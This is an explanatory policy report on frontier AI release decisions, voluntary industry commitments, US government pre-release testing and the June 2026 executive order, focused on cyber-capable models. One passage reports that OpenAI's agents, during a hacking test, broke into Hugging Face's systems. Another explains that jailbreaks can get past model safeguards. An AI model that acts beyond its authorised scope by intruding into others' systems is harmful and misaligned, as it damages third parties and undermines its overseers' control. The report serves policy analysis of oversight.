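# How frontier AI developers decide on releases when governments expect to test models first

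## Release decisions and the three kinds of promise that bear on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which the US company OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Such a model can write text and computer code, answer expert questions and, when connected to tools such as a web browser, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to input.

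The developer then makes the release decision, which covers when the model becomes available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. For instance, a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones.

Since 2023, governments have wanted someone besides the developer to examine frontier models before the public gets them, and developers have responded with three kinds of promise. Voluntary commitments are public promises that several companies make together or to a government, and no law enforces them. In a company safety framework, a developer writes down which levels of capability it considers dangerous and what safeguards each requires. A few developers have also signed testing agreements, which give a government body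 access to their models before or after release. None of these is a binding rule, meaning a legal duty with a penalty for breach. People disagree about whether one kind of promise can replace another, and about what a developer should do when nobody is sure how well a new model can attack computer systems.

### From internal use to published weights

Developers release models in steps, starting with their own staff, and can stop at any step. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about models in internal use. This stage also has its own dangers. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (models set up to plan and act by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists unauthorised action by the model itself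 as a risk during development as well as after release.

Outside testers usually come next. They are private specialists or government staff who get early access, look for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat the safeguards. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would to find its flaws. Pre-release testing, which many documents call "pre-deployment testing", covers both the outside testers' work and the developer's own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for this kind of review under a voluntary arrangement whose details neither side has made public.

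A developer may then choose a limited release to selected users. General release follows, through an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In either case the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so it can monitor how people use the model, close the accounts of people who abuse it, tighten safeguards quickly or withdraw the model.

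Astra shows how these steps can overlap, leaving a model released for some uses but not others. OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to widen that access later for defensive work.

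Publishing a model's weights is the last release step and the only one a developer cannot reverse. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on such "open-weight" models, describes this access as permanent and widely distributed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls safeguards relatively easy to remove once the weights are out. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a downloaded copy can also work entirely offline, where no provider can see their activity.

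This is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what a developer does before release. The paper also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. If that gap holds, a capability that one company keeps behind an API may appear in a downloadable model within about a year, so a limited release delays wider access more than it prevents it. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, in which developers would open access where they can show it is safe and otherwise defer it.

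### Why cyber capability is the hard case

A cyberattack often starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software. The attacker finds the flaw and writes an exploit, a program that uses it to gain access or control. A flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day because they have had no days to fix it. Defenders do much of the same work, since they have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and a working exploit is good evidence that the flaw is real.

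In one test, for example, OpenAI gave Astra 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and asked it to build exploits. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Both would have been very valuable to a criminal, and OpenAI is now disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

A safeguard based only on the request can't reliably distinguish a software maintainer from an attacker, because both may type the same words. The model may then help attackers or refuse defenders. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could weaken national security by depriving defenders of a tool. OpenAI accepted some of this loss with Astra, expecting the safeguards at launch to slow or stop some legitimate security work.

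Biology has a dual-use problem too, since knowledge that helps to make a weapon also helps to make medicines. But someone with good instructions for making a poison still needs equipment, materials and some laboratory skill. An exploit is already software, so fewer obstacles stand between the model's answer and the harm, and the choice of users matters more.

Vetting appeals to developers because it lets them give trusted security teams more access than the public. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers already restrict certain products to vetted organisations. It is still uncertain whether defenders will benefit more than attackers. Hospitals and power companies need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, and there is no standard way to provide it, while attackers can use whatever works. The balance depends partly on who gets access and when, so a developer's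 release decision affects the outcome it is trying to predict. When OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most worrying level, it said that models can strengthen defences but also enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale.

The US government had singled out cyber capability three years earlier. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), archived by AGORA and no longer in force, defines a class of "dual-use foundation models", which includes models that could enable powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. A model belongs to the class even if its developer has added safeguards against such use. The definition therefore separates a model's capabilities from what its users can get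 out of it, and a release decision has to deal with both.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023). The companies promised to red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for all major public releases within scope. They would give significant attention to dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons, models that copy themselves, and cyber capabilities. They added that cyber capabilities could be useful for defence and might be appropriate to include in a product. They also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests, except for details that would be irresponsible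 to disclose.

The wording is looser than the publicity suggested. The phrase "before their release" comes from the accompanying fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The preamble to the full text describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but the numbered commitment on red-teaming sets no deadline for finishing the tests. The scope is also ambiguous. It covers models more powerful than any "currently released", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed among the released models. If "currently" means July 2023, every later frontier model is covered, but if it means the time of each new release, a model that only equals its best rival is not.

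Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

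Governments met at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they recognised they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, both before and after deployment. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to build the capacity for such tests.

The next promise concerned what a company would do with a bad result. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A few already had one, including OpenAI, which had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set capability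 or risk thresholds, the points at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. The company would assess its models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

The pledge to halt dangerous models is much stronger than anything in the 2023 text, and it depends almost entirely on the company's own judgement. The company chooses the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough. It should consider results from outside evaluators, again as appropriate, and must explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, "if at all". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North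 America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

Three months later OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department. NIST, the institute's parent agency, announced the agreements on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the purpose as "pre-release testing of our future models" in a statement quoted by SC Magazine. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals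 With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), and NIST's announcement did not mention any power to delay a release.

These three texts are no longer current. The American institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government has also made new arrangements, including an executive order of June 2026. But the division of labour that the texts set up is still the easiest way to understand the later disputes.

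### Substitutes, complements and five questions

Here, two promises are substitutes if having one reduces the protection the other adds against a harmful release, and complements if having one increases that protection.

Suppose that a government test alone would catch three dangerous models out of ten. If the developer's own tests already catch two of those three, the government test adds only one, so the two sets of tests are substitutes. Now suppose that a developer has promised to hold back any model above a certain threshold but can't reliably tell whether a model is above it. A government test can show whether it is, and the promise commits the developer to holding the model back if so. The test and the promise are complements because each makes the other more useful.

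"Substitute" in this sense is weaker than "replacement". In the first example, the government test still catches a model that the developer would have missed. The definitions also don't cover the political worry that promises from companies may make legislators less inclined to pass a law, even one that the promises would complement well.

To tell which relation holds, one has to know, for each promise, who sets the danger level, who tests the model, who sees the results, who can stop or limit the release, and what happens if the promise is broken.

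| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | US testing agreements, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger level? | Nobody; the text has no threshold | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" | Nobody; NIST announced no threshold |
| Who tests? | The company, with independent experts | The company, with outside evaluators as appropriate | The US AI Safety Institute, in addition to the company |
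| Who sees the results? | The public, through company reports with sensitive details left out | The public in part; home governments in more detail, as appropriate | The institute and the company; NIST announced no duty to publish |
| Who can stop or limit the release? | The company | The company, which promises to hold back a model if it cannot reduce the risk enough | The company; NIST announced no veto |
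| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No announced penalty; the memoranda do not bind in law |

On paper, the Seoul commitments and the testing agreements appear to complement each other. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds but did not guarantee an outside tester, while the American institute gained access to models but had no threshold of its own to apply. The red-teaming promised in 2023 overlaps more with the institute's work, so one is more likely to substitute for the other, at least where both would involve similar tests on the same model. As the last two rows show, only the company can hold back a model under any of the three texts, and none penalizes a broken promise. A developer could therefore sign all of them and still face no legal sanction for releasing a model that its own framework required it to withhold.

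## What the US government asks to test before a release

Since the first testing agreements of 2024, the US government has created two routes for its staff to examine a frontier model before release. One runs through the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The other was created by an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and gives a leading role to an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Both are formally voluntary. Unlike the 2024 agreements, the second route has a danger threshold, but that threshold is not public.

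### The testing centre's agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not list which terms changed.

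As in 2024, the agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release and do related research. NIST's stated aims still include prompting voluntary product improvements, but they now also include helping the government understand what AI models can do and the state of international competition in AI.

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, because a refusal is little evidence of what a model can't do. A model that declines to write an exploit may be unable to write one, or it may be able to but trained not to. An attacker could still use that ability with a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards therefore gives a better idea of the most an attacker could get from the model. To find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat, testers need the version the developer plans to release.

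The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where specialists can use methods and data they could not show a company. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Government testing was clearly routine by then, but it is hard to conclude much else from the figure. NIST gave it just after describing tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so the total may include all three. One model may also account for several evaluations. NIST did not state in the announcement how many evaluations led a developer to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. That number is needed to judge how much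 the government's tests add to the developers' own.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wrote that days after the June order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

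### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-day flaws across the major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes Trump's June executive order as a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models.

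Much of the order that Trump signed on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is about defending computer systems. Section 2 directs agencies to harden federal systems. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators, to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Section 3 covers the release of those models and gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the arrangements.

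Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting several officials, including the White House's National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Read literally, the clause puts the director in charge of the threshold, but Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, takes it to cover the decision on each model as well. That reading fits section 3(b), which lets developers ask the government whether their models qualify.

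The order does not mention CAISI. Section 3 gives the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, a consulting role through the director of NIST. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so it is narrower than CAISI's remit. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under its agreements.

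The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn enough to apply its own safety threshold. Suppose a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can break into well-defended systems without human help. If the NSA shared a detailed finding that a new model can do this, the company would know that the model needs those safeguards. But if the company learns only that its model is "covered", it still has to determine for itself whether the model has passed the company's threshold, because the government's threshold may be set at quite a different level.

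Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework that the agencies had to design with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model qualifies as a covered model, and could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are the organisations chosen to get a model early, so the government's access comes before this limited release, which in turn comes before the general release.

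Many reports, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, mistakenly place the window before public release instead. The mistake matters if a developer plans to spend several weeks with its partners before opening the model to everyone, because the government's window would then start weeks later than the order specifies. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government ten days would still be within the order's wording.

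The order does not provide for a pass or fail decision at the end of the 30 days. Section 3(b) gives the government access to the model and includes duties to protect the developer's secrets, but it does not require the developer to act on a worrying result.

The last part of section 3(b) lets developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The government may know better than a developer which power companies or banks most need to find their flaws early. Sharing the choice also gives the government influence over who gets a valuable product first. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned that officials could use this influence against companies in conflict with the administration. The order has no rule for resolving disagreements between a developer and the government about a partner.

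Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law and policy journal Just Security argued that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order invokes none. The clause covers only "this section", so it does not limit powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites both events to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only.

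A developer could not enforce the 30-day limit in court either if an agency wanted six weeks with a model, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump rejected an earlier version of the order in May. The Washington lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences, both in section 3 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model before trusted partners got it, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14 days. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

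Tom's Hardware also mentions reports of an early, unsigned draft that would have made the review mandatory. This was probably a different document from the 90-day draft. BGR does not list a change from mandatory to voluntary review, which would have been the most important difference, so the 90-day draft was most likely voluntary already.

The cut from ninety days to thirty limits what testers can attempt. A cyber test in which a model works for days on a realistic network takes time to prepare and has to run more than once. Testers who find something alarming will also want to test again after the developer changes the safeguards, and thirty days may not leave time for that second round, as ninety would. For the developer, each day of the testing period delays the first outside use of a model that competitors may soon match.

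### The framework that the companies saw

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day White House staff went through the text with a larger group, which Forlini's sources said included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, though one source said that only a handful had been in the room.

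Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which cites unnamed people briefed on those meetings. By their account, a covered frontier model is closed-source (its weights stay with the developer), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", so the developer of the third-best American model, for example, might not know whether its model qualifies. It is also unclear how these criteria relate to the NSA's benchmark, since under the order a model's cyber capability alone determines whether it is covered.

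The sources told Axios that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late testing makes the results more relevant, since further training can change what a model can do, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems the testers find. Officials from various parts of the administration will carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. The models will be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

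One reported term, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, is ambiguous. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework restricts internal use, and a company might have to pause its own work with the model for a month. But the word could refer to government employees. The order requires protection against insider risk while the government has access to a model, and strictly limiting which officials can open it would be an obvious way to provide that.

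#### Why open models fall outside

According to Axios, the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The exclusion does not come from the order, under which only cyber capability counts. It is surprising because testing before release is most useful for open models, since nobody can recall published weights. Nolan also points out that the exclusion would seem to exempt the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

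The Chinese example is weaker than it looks, because a voluntary American framework could hardly make those companies submit their models. There is also a case for concentrating on closed models. As long as open models trail the closed frontier, testing the leading closed ones lets the government learn early what anyone will later be able to download, and prepare defences. This doesn't help when an American developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and for such a developer the exclusion removes the only federal review designed around cyber risk.

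### Secrecy and the complaints about it

The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to see its details. The White House official explained that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

A Semafor columnist made a fuller case for privacy, although he agreed that a secret process does not inspire confidence (Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*). In his view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what upcoming models can do. That knowledge could be valuable for both cyberattack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private anyway.

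This is a good reason to hide test results and the exact benchmark tasks, but it hardly applies to procedure, since an adversary gains little from knowing when the 30 days start or how a developer can contest a designation. De Mooy draws a comparison with export controls, where the government has for decades published the technical limits above which encryption products and computer hardware need a licence, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She would have officials keep the tests secret but publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review.

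Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Those left out cannot tell whether the framework might apply to their next model. Nolan found that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some of them fear that customers will come to prefer closed models because these look "government-approved".

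More than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, raised these complaints in a letter to Trump on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts of the framework may have to stay secret, but argues that sharing the rest with only the largest companies could entrench their models and help them shape the rules in their favour.

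The commercial harm is still a prediction, and neither the letter nor Nolan's report cites a customer that has switched. The exclusion may help companies that are trying to catch up, since they face one fewer obstacle. The lack of information is harder to dispute. A company that has to guess whether its model qualifies cannot plan a release around the review as a large competitor that attended the August meeting can.

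### Attempts to obtain the text

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the complete framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026).

The government answered on 30 October. The Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, adding that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

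The government had to list what it was withholding. One item is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which supports the official's claim that the framework was ready on time. Another is a draft executive order of 24 May. It is not public whether this is the 90-day draft or a later revision.

For the framework, the government relied on exemption 1, which protects classified national security information; exemption 3, which covers what another statute keeps secret; and exemption 5, which covers privileged communications within the government. Its use of exemption 1 seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, or the government classified the text later. The lawsuit may settle the question if a judge reviews the exemptions.

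The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, and it appears to have remained unpublished in early December. The administration did publish dates for a separate accord on companies' internal controls, which six technology companies signed in September, but none of those dates concerns government access to a model before release. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

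### A release calendar under the order

For example, an American company might be training a closed model that it expects to exceed the NSA's threshold. It plans to release the model to chosen security teams on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 29 March. A full 30 days of government access before the first outside release would begin on 30 January.

| Date | Step under the order | What the developer has to choose |
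|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | The developer can ask whether the model qualifies | Whether to ask now, with an unfinished model, or later |
| 30 January 2027 | Last start date for a full 30 days of government access | Whether to grant 30 days, fewer or none |
| February | The government tests the model and helps to select partners | Which partners to propose, and what to do about any findings |
| 1 March | Limited release to trusted partners | Whether to go ahead if the government wants more time |
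| 29 March | General release; the order sets no date for it | Whether to keep to the plan or restrict the model further |

If the company had relied on the press reports that count back from public release, it would have given the government the model on 27 February, two days before the partners received it.

The first choice is awkward because the order refers to models "under development", while officials reportedly want to see nearly finished ones. An early answer would help the company plan, but a "no" in October could be out of date by January if the model improves. Waiting gives a more reliable answer but could delay the release, since no published rule limits how long the NSA may take to decide. If the answer is "no" and still holds in January, the company has nothing more to do under the order, though CAISI might still test the model under an agreement with the company. No public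 document states whether time spent on a CAISI test counts towards the 30 days.

In January the company could refuse access. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but according to the analysis on Mondaq, refusal could bring national security scrutiny and damage the company's reputation, and participation may be close to mandatory in practice. If the company agrees, it has to decide whether to supply a version without safeguards. CAISI's testers often get one, but the reported terms of the framework do not mention it. The company should also plan for the possibility that its engineers will lose some access in February, when they would normally be finishing the product.

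Suppose that on 1 March the agencies ask for two more weeks. De Mooy notes that the order does not define when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. She proposes that release should be the default once the period ends, unless the government names a legal power to restrict the model and explains its reasons. Under the current order, the company can wait, or it can release on schedule and risk a conflict with a government that has other powers. If it waits and keeps the four weeks with partners, general release moves to 12 April.

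A bad test result would be harder to deal with than a late one. The testers might report in the last week of February that the model can take over a company network on its own. The order does not require the developer to withhold the model, and better safeguards could take much longer to build than the remaining few days. What happens on 1 March would then depend on the developer's own safety framework and whether the developer follows it.

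## The case for relying on voluntary testing and company frameworks

Many officials and executives would leave the release decision with the developer even if a government test raises concerns. They most want to avoid licensing, which would require a company to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. They argue that developers understand their models better than a regulator could, and that waiting for a licence would hold back defenders and help large companies and foreign rivals.

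### Voluntary testing or no government role

Opponents of licensing disagree about whether the government should test models at all. Trump's June order supports testing as long as developers can refuse it, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as a licensing scheme. Others fear that voluntary tests will become compulsory in practice. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned him in May that a voluntary review could become mandatory over time. The government restricted two releases in June, which gave this fear some support, although the export controls it used against Anthropic did not depend on the testing framework.

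Vice President JD Vance would rely on competition and existing product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm their defective products cause. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*. He added that the government could build on this approach if it stopped working. He also thought careful regulation could make people safer.

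Liability leaves the release decision with the developer and gives it a financial reason to be careful. But it works poorly for cyberattacks, because a hacked hospital may never learn which model helped the attackers, and the developer can argue that the attackers caused the harm.

How much a company's safety framework has to do depends on which of these positions prevails. Government testers may catch a mistake in the company's own assessment. If they have no role, the framework has to make up for the lack of government testing as well as the lack of a law.

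### Knowledge, ageing rules and candour

A developer can study its model's training data, its earlier versions and the records of how staff use it, while an outsider with a few weeks of access mostly sees how the model responds to tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for the company's safety claims and to guard against blind spots.

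But the company that knows most about a model also has the most to lose from delaying its release. Outsiders may also know more than the company about a particular danger. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how their specialised knowledge lets them think of new ways to probe a system. A developer can fill gaps in its expertise by inviting them to test the model, but it still has a conflict of interest because it decides what to do about their findings.

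Another argument is that thresholds and tests written into law go out of date within months. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. Suppose a 2023 law had required developers to check whether a chatbot would explain how to write an exploit. By 2026 it was more important to know whether an agent could break into a network by itself, and a developer could have obeyed the law without finding out. Testers are still unsure how to measure such abilities. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the specific settings of a test.

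This is a strong argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against a legal duty to test. Legislators can impose the duty and let an agency update the details, as the June order does by leaving the cyber threshold to the NSA director. A company can revise its framework faster than an agency can revise a rule, but it can also loosen a threshold when its next model is about to cross it. Defenders of company frameworks must rely on customers, staff and the press to punish that, and studies of how companies keep their promises could show whether they do.

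Supporters also expect companies to be more candid when they aren't penalised for it. Under licensing, a developer that reports an alarming result gives the regulator a reason to refuse the licence, so it may avoid the most revealing tests. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, used a mathematical model of companies and regulators to identify a related problem. A company that does more than the law requires may prevent new legislation, but if the legislation passes anyway, regulators may demand more from that company than from its rivals. An AI developer that showed it could afford unusually strong safeguards would run the same risk.

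Voluntary arrangements give testers considerable access. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Freedom from penalties seems to increase what testers see more than what the public learns. A law could offer some of the same protection by barring regulators from punishing companies for what they report voluntarily.

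### Delay, cost and foreign rivals

"The best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense," Vance said, and he wanted technology companies to have stronger tools to protect their systems. If a regulator holds back a model that is good at finding flaws, software makers have to wait for it too, which leaves their systems exposed when attackers can find the same flaws some other way. A licensing rule could apply only to general release and give trusted partners earlier access, which would protect those partners. A rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program might be left out, although the same is true of the limited releases that developers choose for themselves.

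Licensing would also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If preparing an application cost $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Vance was suspicious of the large companies that asked for rules. In ANI's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, he described frontier developers as "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". However, a legislature could exempt small developers from licensing, and voluntary arrangements can also favour large companies, as the complaints about the unpublished testing framework show.

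Competition with China is perhaps the administration's most frequent argument. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said of AI in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a 30-day review uses up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. The delay doesn't accumulate if every model waits 30 days and the developer keeps training the next one in the meantime. A licensing process without a deadline could use up far more of the lead. The argument is therefore persuasive against open-ended review, but much less so against a short review, whether voluntary or required by law.

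### How a threat of law can strengthen a promise

Economists studying environmental policy have asked why a company would restrain itself when no law requires it to. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models polluting companies that act voluntarily so that the public won't campaign for a law.

In outline, companies in the model first choose how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. If they campaign, the political process determines whether a law passes and how strict it is. The companies can foresee all this, so they restrain themselves just enough to make a campaign not worth the time and money, provided that this is cheaper for them than the law they would otherwise expect.

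In a simplified version, let *L* be the value to the public of a law, *V* the value of the companies' voluntary restraint, *p* the chance that a campaign succeeds and *c* the cost of campaigning. The public campaigns only if

*p* × (*L* − *V*) > *c*.

The least restraint that prevents a campaign is therefore *V* = *L* − *c*/*p*, or zero if that number is negative. Suppose the law is worth 10 to the public and the campaign costs 4.

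| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary restraint needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 40% or less | 0 |

Lowering the chance of a law from 100% to 50% cuts voluntary restraint by two thirds. Companies have much less to fear from a law at 50%, though they may be just as sincere.

The public isn't necessarily worse off for accepting the offer. In the first row, a campaign would win a law worth 10 at a cost of 4, leaving the public with 6, the same amount the companies offer. The companies keep the public out of politics by making people better off, whereas a company usually keeps a competitor out of a market by making entry less attractive. Lyon added in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that citizens who hold back save their political resources and can still campaign later if the companies do too little.

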